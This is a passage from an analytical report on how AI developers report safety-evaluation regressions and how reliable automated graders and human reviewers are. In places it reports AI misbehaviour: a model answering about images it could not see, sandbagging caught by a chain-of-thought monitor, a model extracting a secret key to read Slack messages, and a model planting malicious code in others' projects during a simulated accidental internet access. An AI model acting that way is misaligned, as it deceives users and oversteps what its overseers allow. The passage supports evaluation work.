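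The same card also reports that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualized text in OpenAI's internal testing. Its score for sexual content nevertheless rose slightly, from 0.917 to 0.927, which on its own would suggest that the model had become a little stricter. OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT to counter the drop in refusals.

OpenAI's most informative explanation in the card concerns deception. In one test, it removed the images from questions about charts and measured how often the model answered anyway instead of saying that it could not see a chart. GPT-5.2 Thinking did this much more often than GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI suspected that some prompts contributed to the increase because they required a strict format, such as a single integer, which left no room to say the chart was missing. It therefore reported the results separately for strict prompts, where the rate rose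 from 34.3% to 88.8%, and lenient ones, where it rose from 34.1% to 54%. The format explains much of the increase, but the model still got worse by about 20 points on prompts that let it object. Readers can use the separate results to judge how much the format matters, which they could not do if OpenAI had only described a manual review.

### GPT-5.2-Codex and the argument from intended use

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published a week later, covers GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 tuned for long programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.933 on the jailbreak test, compared with 0.967 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the violation rate doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. Instead of blaming the grader again, OpenAI called the result acceptable because it did not expect people to use the model in chat products.

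The argument is that the failures are real but few people will encounter them. This is reasonable for many of the test's categories, since programmers seldom ask their coding tool for emotional support, but somebody looking for harmful instructions can ask a coding tool for them. The test can't show how many people will encounter the failures, because that depends on who uses the tool and what they type into it.

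The argument also doesn't cover the cybersecurity test, which is the closest to the model's actual work. OpenAI measured how often the models followed its policy on cybersecurity requests, which allows teaching and defensive work but not, for example, help with writing malware. On data from real use, GPT-5.2 Thinking complied 96.6% of the time and GPT-5.2-Codex 92.1%, so the violation rate was 3.4% for the general model and 7.9% for the coding model. OpenAI described Codex as "slightly below" GPT-5.2 Thinking and noted that it was better than GPT-5.1 Thinking, which complied 86.6% of the time.

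### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

The content scores for these models come from what OpenAI calls Production Benchmarks. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5, its recent models had almost perfect scores on the older standard test, so it could no longer use that test to tell whether a new model was better. OpenAI planned to stop publishing the test and replaced it with conversations that represent difficult examples from real use. It built the new set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns in each card that the error rates are not typical of average traffic.

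The warning matters because some of the scores look alarming. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.790 for harassment in OpenAI's table, meaning the grader marked 21% of its responses as violations. Without the warning, a reader might conclude that one in five harassment-related conversations, or even one in five of all conversations, produces a violation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also estimates how often the model would violate policy in ordinary use. OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to GPT-5.2 Thinking, with identifying details removed. It replaced the last response in each with a new one from GPT-5.4 Thinking, then used software to label the new responses. From the results, it estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. The 21% violation rate on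 the hard prompts is roughly 450 times as high.

Both figures can be right. One measures how the model handles conversations chosen for their difficulty, and the other how often violations would occur in everyday use before other safeguards apply. If such difficult conversations are rare, a regression on them may hardly change the everyday rate, though it can still matter a great deal to the people who have them.

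OpenAI used the traffic estimate mainly to detect large regressions. In earlier research, the method had predicted whether a violation rate would increase very significantly. But traffic changes over time, and the reconstruction can't fully reproduce the tools and settings of the original conversations, which limits what the estimate can show.

OpenAI's scores for nominally the same model also change from card to card. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.859 for harassment in its own card and 0.810 in the GPT-5.4 card three months later. That 4.9-point difference is larger than the two-point drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI cautions that it uses the latest version of each earlier model, so the model may have changed as well as the test. The gap between neighbouring models changed less. GPT-5.2 Thinking beat GPT-5.1 Thinking by 11.0 points in the first card and 10.4 in the second.

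### GPT-5.5 and the translation requests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026) contains the clearest claim of grader error. The score for hateful content fell from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.868 for GPT-5.5, so the measured violation rate more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.2%. In a footnote, OpenAI attributed the score to requests to translate text containing forbidden content. Translating such text does not break its policy.

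This brief explanation gives the type of request and the rule that the grader misapplied, so an outside tester could put similar translation requests to both models. OpenAI left the 0.868 in the table with an asterisk and did not add a corrected score. If the earlier model refused to translate the text, its score was higher partly because it refused requests that the policy allows.

The extremism score fell from 1.000 for GPT-5.4 to 0.925 for GPT-5.5 and has no asterisk. OpenAI wrote that the regressions in most categories were not statistically significant, meaning that differences of that size could easily arise by chance. One reason may be that the tests are small. An update from August 2026 lists six models' extremism scores, and each is 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906, which match 50, 49 and 48 acceptable responses out of 53. If the test has 53 prompts, GPT-5.5 failed on four and GPT-5.4 on none,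 and a difference at least that large would occur about 12% of the time between two equally safe models. With so few prompts, only a large regression would count as significant. However, the number of prompts may be a multiple of 53, or OpenAI may average the scores in some other way.

Whether a difference is statistically significant depends on the size of the test as well as the model's behavior, so a small test can't rule out a regression of several points. Even if four failures on extremism prompts aren't statistically significant, somebody could still read and describe those responses.

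### GPT-5.6 in simulation and in use

For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI turned the traffic estimate into a forecast. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, without images or other media, from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. It then generated new final responses with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and compared them with GPT-5.5 responses simulated in the same way. This keeps errors that affect both simulations from looking like a difference between the models.

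OpenAI found two statistically significant changes. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of outputs, and disallowed responses on mental health fell by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. At these rates, a million responses would include about 200 more with disallowed sexual content than before. OpenAI judged that this increase did not materially change the model's overall risk, because the rate was low and met its safety bar.

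The forecast is much better documented than most manual reviews. OpenAI names the statistical test, a two-sided Fisher exact test with a threshold of 0.1, and says it did not correct for testing many categories at once. With ten independent categories and no real changes, about one would be expected to cross that threshold by chance. Not correcting is the more cautious choice for a safety check, because it makes false alarms more likely and missed regressions less likely. To detect a difference as small as 0.02 points at this threshold, OpenAI would have needed roughly 80,000 responses from each model, far more than the Production Benchmarks appear to use.

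To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic and compared the estimates with what had actually happened. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI could not check the forecast in the earlier GPT-5.5 card this way because it had since changed the method too much. For the same reason, its estimate of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.6 Sol is not comparable with the figure of 47 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the difference does not show that harassment fell by four fifths.

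A month later, offline tests and live use gave different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, covers a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT. In one set of tests, software plays a user who steers a long conversation towards a sensitive subject, such as self-harm, and responds to what the model writes. On self-harm, the new model scored 0.901, compared with 0.967 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced. The violation rate tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, and OpenAI called the regression statistically significant.

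However, OpenAI did not see more undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the model with real users. It did not conclude that the offline test was wrong, and it promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the two results differed.

Both results could be correct. Suppose the old model gives bad responses about self-harm to two of every 100,000 ordinary messages, and the new model to six. A trial with 5,000 messages to each model would average 0.1 bad responses from the old model and 0.3 from the new one, so it would probably find none from either. OpenAI reports the live result without a count or a trial size, so readers can't judge whether the trial could have detected the problem.

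The result also depends on the comparison model. The May version of GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 0.852 on self-harm, so the August model did better than the May version but worse than the June one. OpenAI compared it with the June version, which people were using at the time and which was the least favorable comparison on this test.

In the ordinary content tests, OpenAI reported no significant differences for Sol except on gore, where the score fell from 0.827 to 0.765, and sexual content, where it fell from 0.970 to 0.914. For sexual content, OpenAI pointed to an additional ChatGPT filter intended to stop graphic material from reaching users. As with Codex, OpenAI argues that fewer people will be exposed to the regression, which remains in the model. In the update, OpenAI also describes Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, as comparable "with the exception of gore". Luna's gore score had improved,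 to 0.865, so "exception" refers to a regression in Sol and an improvement in Luna.

OpenAI attaches a more general caveat to the jailbreak tests in both GPT-5.6 cards. In these tests, an automated attacker makes repeated attempts, and the model succeeds only if it resists all of them. OpenAI notes that at high numbers of attempts, the grader has to be as robust as the model, and it asks readers to treat the results, including regressions, as "directional rather than definitive". Even rare grader errors add up over many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail at least once in 50 attempts about 39% of the time.

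### GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI kept the Production Benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and renamed the measure "safe completion rate". It reported that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in every category. In the image tests, only the score for hateful content fell, and OpenAI described the drop as not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a smaller update in October, also has a section on challenging prompts.

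The improvements deserve the same scrutiny as the regressions. Astra scored 91.5% in the fixed cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tests used prompts that attacking software had written to defeat past GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that lower scores for the older models are therefore expected. The 95% confidence intervals it gives account only for chance, not for prompts that put one of the models at a disadvantage. To test whether the improvement was more general, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data.

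For Astra, OpenAI also applied the traffic simulation to its own staff's programming tasks, this time to look for misaligned actions such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI's monitor rates each action from 0 to 4, where level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The card describes four of Astra's flagged cases, including one in which it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Outsiders can use the definition, count and examples to judge for themselves how serious the failures are.

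In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra never attacked a decoy system planted near a difficult hacking challenge. The same card includes a less favourable result from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which simulated a different situation in which the model seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra took actions such as trying to slip malicious code into other people's software projects. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly. AISI noted that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it was unclear how the model would behave in a real one. OpenAI published both results and warned that its own count of zero did not show that Astra would respect every limit in practice.

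OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and then adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz praised the plain reporting and judged that the change solved part of the problem, but wanted OpenAI to be more curious about why scores had fallen elsewhere.

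### Reviews of missed cases, and tests that disappear

Most manual reviews in the cards cover only what the grader flagged. OpenAI went further in April 2026, when it added a section on chain-of-thought monitoring to its GPT-5.2 card and updated the one in its GPT-5.4 card. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and a monitor is a second model that checks that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Sensitivity and specificity apply to the monitor as they do to a grader.

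GPT-5.2 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking in two groups of tests. In one, called Memory, the monitor's specificity fell sharply. OpenAI read the false positives and found that in many cases the model had used a hint in its reasoning, as the monitor reported. A separate grader had marked the monitor wrong because the hint had no visible effect on the final answer. OpenAI concluded that the test might account for a substantial part of the regression, but it could not fully rule out that the model had overstated its use of the hint.

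The monitor's sensitivity also fell in the other group, which tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI read the cases that the monitor had missed, and they appeared to be genuine. The model wrote that it should not use a hint towards a wrong answer, yet became more likely to choose a wrong answer. The same kind of review had cast doubt on the first regression but confirmed this one. That doubt is more credible because the reviewers evidently did not blame the test every time.

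For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI again attributed much of the regression in the Memory and Anti-Scheming test groups to mismatches between the monitor and the grader. It decided to leave both test groups out of future cards until it had improved them.

OpenAI has changed other tests with awkward results. GPT-5.2 Instant had regressed on a jailbreak test, which OpenAI replaced with a harder one before launching GPT-5.4. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged the hate category, where the translation requests had caused trouble, with harassment. OpenAI gave sensible reasons for both changes, and developers should fix flawed tests. But readers can no longer use the old jailbreak test to see whether the regression in GPT-5.2 Instant went away. OpenAI could solve this by running both the old and new tests for one release.

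### Anthropic's scores and its closer readings

Anthropic also uses software to narrow down what people read. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model graded 1,000 sampled transcripts and a researcher then read those it had flagged. Stating the sample size is more informative than writing only "our manual review", because readers can work out how rare a problem could be and still go unnoticed. For example, a failure that occurs in one transcript in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. However, the human judgment covers only the flagged transcripts.

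In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that 97.98% of the model's responses were harmless when tested through the API, the interface for software developers, and 99.17% were harmless on claude.ai, its chat product. Despite these high scores, the card also describes worse behaviour in mental-health conversations, which the percentages alone don't show.

An overall rate can hide such a problem. Suppose one test prompt in 20 concerns mental health, and the failure rate on those prompts rises from 2% to 10%. The overall rate of harmless responses would fall by only 0.4 percentage points, and a small improvement elsewhere could cancel that. A test can also miss the problem if the behaviour emerges only after many messages. OpenAI gives this as a reason for using long simulated conversations.

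The two percentages for Opus 4.8 correspond to failure rates of 2.02% through the API and 0.83% on claude.ai, so harmful responses were about 2.4 times as common through the API. The first figure applies to a company that builds its own product on the API, and the second to a person chatting on Anthropic's website. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and the results in the older cards don't show how those models behave.

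Developers have little to gain from criticising their own model when it scores well, so such criticism is usually more credible than reassurance after a bad score. It may still be incomplete, because developers choose which conversations to examine and which findings to publish.

### The four developers compared

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is harder to place. It is unconfirmed whether its card for Grok 4.20 gives any findings from human reviewers alongside the automated scores, and the answer affects how to read those scores. If a card contains only automated results, nothing in it can contradict them, but that is not evidence that people looked and agreed.

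In the table, "unconfirmed" means the answer is unknown, not that the developer left it out. The Google entries cover the seven Gemini cards from November 2025 to September 2026, and the Anthropic entries cover Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores or changes only | Changes only | Absolute scores | Absolute scores | Unconfirmed |
| Uncertainty | No margins of error | Significance noted for many results; confidence intervals for some | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
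| Cause given for a regression | The same sentence in every card: false positives or not egregious | Varies by result: grader errors, permitted requests, intended use, chance | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Number of outputs reviewed by people | Not given | Not given for the content-safety reviews | Flagged transcripts from a sample of 1,000 (Opus 4.6) | Unconfirmed |
| Unresolved regressions admitted | None described as unresolved | Yes, including jailbreaks (GPT-5.2 Instant) and self-harm (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Worse behaviour in mental-health conversations reported (Opus 4.8); whether resolved is unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

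## How often automated graders and human reviewers are wrong

When a developer dismisses flagged outputs as false positives, it assumes that the human reviewer is right and the grader is wrong. Studies partly support this assumption, since they find that graders make many mistakes, especially on disguised requests. But people also disagree about what is harmful, and a reviewer who checks a grader's flags already knows things that can sway their judgment.

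### Missed violations and false alarms

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four openly available graders on 100 model responses. Three human annotators had labelled half of the responses harmful and half safe by majority vote. The researchers then used a language model to rewrite the responses in the style of a story while keeping their meaning. In a new round of annotation, humans without access to the original labels gave the rewritten versions the same labels, but the graders' results changed considerably.

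| Grader | Harmful responses missed, original | Harmful responses missed, story style | Safe responses flagged, original | Safe responses flagged, story style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each group has only 50 responses, so one response changes a figure by two percentage points. Even so, the story style made three of the four graders miss more harm and raise fewer false alarms. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures occurred mostly in creative work such as historical fiction. In this experiment, fiction led graders to miss violations more often than to report false ones.

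WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original responses, did far worse on a Chinese test. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) disguised risky prompts in 21 ways, such as splitting a request into fragments or hiding it in the first characters of successive lines. They collected about 35,000 responses from four models and ran seven graders on them. WildGuard missed 77% of the violations, and even the best grader missed 36%. Six of the graders flagged between 3% and 15% of the acceptable responses, while the seventh, PolyGuard, flagged 69%. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which language models proposed and three experts checked only in samples. Still, the gap between 2% and 77% suggests that a grader's accuracy on one set of outputs is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

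Whether a grader produces more false positives or false negatives depends partly on how common violations are. YuFeng-XGuard, the grader that missed 36% of violations in the Chinese test, flagged only 12% of acceptable responses. But there were about four acceptable responses for every violation, so about 44% of its flags were wrong.

The imbalance grows when violations are rare. Suppose that 100 of the 12,000 outputs in the earlier example are real violations. A grader that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 150 of the 11,900 acceptable outputs (1.3%) produces 240 flags. A developer could then truthfully report that most flags were mistaken, even though the grader was very accurate.

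In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) found an even higher share of false positives. They attacked four open models with five methods and kept 6,642 responses that an automated grader had flagged as harmful. Human labellers rated 5,205 of them, or 78%, as harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the grader thousands of chances to flag a harmless response by mistake.

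Schwinn and colleagues then ran four other graders on a selection of these responses, half harmful and half harmless, and found them only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. This result applies to hard cases, because the selection excludes everything the first grader passed, including the plain refusals that most graders would label correctly. For some requests, the four graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so the graders on a panel like AILuminate's can all make the same mistake.

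### What misleads a grader

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested how well 11 language models judge which of two responses is safer. On 2,303 pairs, the models agreed with the majority of three human annotators 62% to 71% of the time, and less than 60% of the time on self-harm. An apology can also make a response look safer to these graders than it is. When two responses were identical except that one began with an apology, the correct answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic one almost every time. In more realistic comparisons between two models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed how often they were judged safer by up to 15 percentage points. Using a panel of three graders with opposing biases reduced the effect but did not remove it.

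Government AI safety institutes and other public bodies found a similar weakness when they tested two open models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers and the automated grader disagreed most often about responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, many of which the grader passed.

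Grader errors can distort a comparison between two models. Suppose an older model surrounds harmful content with apologies and warnings, and its successor gives the same content without them. A grader may flag only the successor's outputs, so the measured violation rate rises although neither model is safer. Reviewing the successor's flagged outputs would not reveal the error, because those flags would all be correct and the grader's mistakes would be among the older model's outputs that it passed.

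Rewording the grader's instructions can also change the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade six models' responses to 400 harmful requests, using 12 differently worded sets of instructions that shared the same definition of harm. The measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one wording (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower rate with another (15.0% against 16.8%). Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was most accurate.

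Some subjects are harder to grade than others. In Zhang's experiment, the choice of wording changed the overall rate for copyright requests by 39.6 points but did not change the rate for harassment. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders are better at recognizing explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

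A grader may also apply a different policy from the one in its instructions. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 graders unusual safety policies, such as allowing sexual content. The graders mostly kept to the line between safe and unsafe content that they had learned in training. They were better at using new facts, and short explanations of recent slang and events improved their accuracy.

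This may help explain why the grader flagged GPT-5.5's translations of forbidden text, which OpenAI's policy allows. Yang and colleagues use the opposite rule. In one of their examples, a model translates a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers. YuFeng-XGuard labelled the translation safe, and Yang and colleagues count that label as an error because the translation repeats the harmful message without comment. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the same label could have been correct. A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which policy the reference labels follow.

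According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, two open models that classify text according to a written policy matched the reference labels in 46.3% and 43.6% of cases. These figures understate the models' accuracy on individual policies, because OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if every label matched. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, 46.3% would correspond to about 92.6% accuracy on each policy.

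### Differences between languages

In the joint test by the government institutes, the grader and the human annotators disagreed on the labels for 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed on 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. The grader matched people more closely in Swahili than in French or Japanese, although far more text is available for training models in French and Japanese. Different annotators worked on each language, and some languages had only part of the prompts, so the grader may not be the cause of all the variation.

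Two other graders agreed with human labels less often in Swahili than in Korean. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), Qwen Guard matched the human labels on all 50 Korean responses but only 35 of 50 Swahili ones. Gemma Guard matched 44 in Korean and 32 in Swahili. However, the annotators read the responses in Korean translations by GPT-5, so a bad translation could look like a grader error.

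Automated graders and people can disagree on well over 5% of responses in a language. If grader error affected Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash differently, it could have produced the 5.4-point multilingual regression of Gemini 3.8 Flash or hidden a larger one. Google could settle the question by publishing how often its grader agrees with people in each language, separately for the two models.

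### Agreement beyond chance

If two reviewers label nearly every output acceptable, they will agree most of the time even if they choose their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of outputs on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 outputs.

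| | B: violation | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: violation** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **A: acceptable** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If two reviewers each mark 10 of 100 outputs as violations and agree on 90 outputs overall, their observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.90. By chance, both would choose "violation" for 1% of the outputs (0.1 × 0.1) and "acceptable" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so their expected agreement (pₑ) is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Of the 15 outputs that at least one reviewer marked as violations, both marked only five. If each reviewer had marked half of the outputs as violations and they still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80.

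Researchers often describe kappa values between about 0.6 and 0.8 as substantial agreement. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports a kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4o as the grader and bilingual people who checked a 5% sample. In Zhang's experiment, the average kappa between two wordings of the instructions was 0.62, although the same model did all the grading. When Zhang also varied the model, the average fell to 0.47.

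### How far people agree about harm

Experts can disagree even more than graders do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four language models to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists followed the same instructions and scored each response on eight aspects of safety and quality. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum.

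The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some gave consistently higher scores than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they gave coherent reasons based on different approaches to treatment, which prioritized safety, keeping the patient engaged, or cultural context. Averaging their scores would hide these differences. If a developer asked one psychiatrist to review a regression on self-harm prompts, such as the one OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, the verdict could depend on which psychiatrist it chose.

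More specific criteria may help raters agree. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers responses to users with symptoms of psychosis, and clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write its criteria. Human raters who applied these criteria reached substantial agreement. But the raters were not clinicians, so they may have had fewer professional convictions to disagree about, and a yes-or-no question about one condition is easier to agree on than a broad judgment of quality.

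A reviewer's background can also affect how they label a conversation. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes one in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot replies enthusiastically. Of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters, although each group had only about 25 people. If a developer had picked three raters at random from the 96 with a definite opinion, the majority would have called it safe about 30% of the time.

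*Just a strange pic* (2025) found that women, on average, rated AI-generated images as more harmful than men did. In the multilingual test, annotators also occasionally changed their own labels when they saw the same prompt again.

### What reviewers know before they read

A reviewer who receives only flagged outputs knows the grader's verdict before reading them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of such knowledge on 410 people who labelled themes in excerpts from community discussions, some with labels suggested by a language model and others without. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident and shifted their labels strongly towards the model's. The model also scored higher on accuracy when measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions than against labels from people who had not.

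Finding themes in a discussion differs from finding policy violations, but both require judgment. If safety reviewers respond the same way, they will uphold too many of the grader's incorrect flags.

Pressure to launch would have the opposite effect. Reviewers who work for the developer may know that a release depends on their answers, and every flag they overturn makes the model look safer. In the example with 150 false positives and 90 real violations, reviewers who wrongly cleared one in five violations would report 168 false positives. There is no reason to expect this pressure to exactly cancel the influence of the grader's label.

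A similar problem arises in clinical trials, where the people who assess patients may know who received the new treatment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that assessors who know this exaggerate the treatment's benefit on average when the outcome is a subjective yes-or-no judgment (ratio of odds ratios 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). At that ratio, if assessors who did not know found that the treatment reduced the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, those who knew would on average report a reduction of almost half. The difference disappeared when the review combined subjective and objective outcomes.

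Other reviews are more cautious. *The impact of blinding on trial results* found that unblinded assessors may overestimate benefits, but rated the certainty of that evidence as low, and as moderate for comparisons of blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* concluded that the bias can go in either direction and is unpredictable in size. A reader therefore can't correct an unblinded safety review by subtracting a standard amount.

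### Blind review and second opinions

To blind a review, a developer can remove the grader's labels and the models' names from the outputs. The developer also needs to mix in outputs that the grader passed, because removing the labels is not enough if the grader flagged every output under review. In the earlier example, reviewers might receive the new model's 240 flagged outputs, the old model's 180 and another 420 that the grader had passed, all in random order. Two people would label each output separately, and a third would settle their disagreements. The developer could publish a kappa with the result.

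Researchers already use parts of this procedure. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), three experts with psychiatric training rated responses in 1,000 conversations without knowing which model or person had written them. For the Chinese test, Yang and colleagues had three experts label each inspected response independently before comparing decisions. OpenAI hid the models' names from the red teamers who compared GPT-5 with o3. Vij and colleagues recommend cross-checking and blind testing for future multilingual evaluations.

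The evidence that these methods work is mostly indirect. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues supports hiding the grader's label, because people chose different labels when they didn't see suggestions. The evidence for hiding the model's name comes from the medical studies, though the practice is far from universal even in medicine. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* cites earlier reviews in which unblinded assessment exaggerated effects by 27% to 68%.

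Blinding also has practical limits. Reviewers may recognize a model by its style, and a company's employees will usually know that a launch is approaching even if they can't tell which outputs come from the new model. A second reviewer can catch careless mistakes, but two reviewers with the same training may make the same mistake. If they disagree on principle, as the psychiatrists did, a third vote produces a label but doesn't settle the question. The developer can then report how often the reviewers split and on which subjects, so that readers don't mistake a narrow majority for a clear answer.

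## What checking only the flagged outputs can show

Even if reviewers label every output correctly, they can't tell whether a new model is less safe than the old one by reading only the outputs that the grader flagged in the new model. They can calculate what share of the flags were false positives, but that share can be very high even when real violations have doubled.

### A regression in which most flags are false positives

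Sensitivity is the share of real violations that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. A hypothetical grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 would miss 20% of violations and wrongly flag 10% of acceptable outputs. These figures are not pessimistic, since no grader in the Chinese test by Yang and colleagues reached a sensitivity of 0.80.

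Suppose a developer sends the same 10,000 prompts to two models. The old model breaks the policy on 2% of them and the new model on 4%.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 200 | 400 |
| Real violations flagged (80%) | 160 | 320 |
| Acceptable outputs | 9,800 | 9,600 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged (10%) | 980 | 960 |
| Total flags | 1,140 | 1,280 |

The flag rate (the share of outputs the grader flags) rises from 11.4% to 12.8%, so the model card reports a regression of 1.4 percentage points. Reviewers then read the new model's 1,280 flagged outputs and find 960 of them (75%) acceptable. The developer can truthfully write that most of the flags were false positives, even though the new model breaks the policy twice as often as the old one.

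The false positives can't explain the increase, because the old model had slightly more of them. When violations are rare, most of this grader's flags will be false positives whether a model is getting better or worse. In this example, the share of flags that were false positives fell from 86% to 75%.

If the reviewers had also read the old model's flagged outputs, they would have confirmed 160 violations, compared with 320 for the new model. They would have seen the doubling without reading any of the outputs that the grader passed.

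### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have long had a formula for this problem, because a medical test also misses some cases and raises false alarms. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. Let v be the true violation rate, f the flag rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The flags consist of the violations that the grader catches and the acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags:

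f = s·v + (1 − c)·(1 − v)

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms with v gives

f = v·(s + c − 1) + (1 − c)

and solving for v gives the correction:

v = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the old model, this is (0.114 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.014 / 0.70, or 2%. For the new model, it is 0.028 / 0.70, or 4%. Both results equal the true rates.

If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, the formula also gives the change in the true rate:

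change in true rate = change in flag rate / (s + c − 1)

Here, dividing 1.4 points by 0.70 gives 2 points. The divisor is below 1 for every imperfect grader that does better than chance, so a grader with the same error rates on both models makes a regression look smaller than it is. A reader who hears that the grader is unreliable will probably discount the regression, but the correct adjustment is to raise the estimate of its size.

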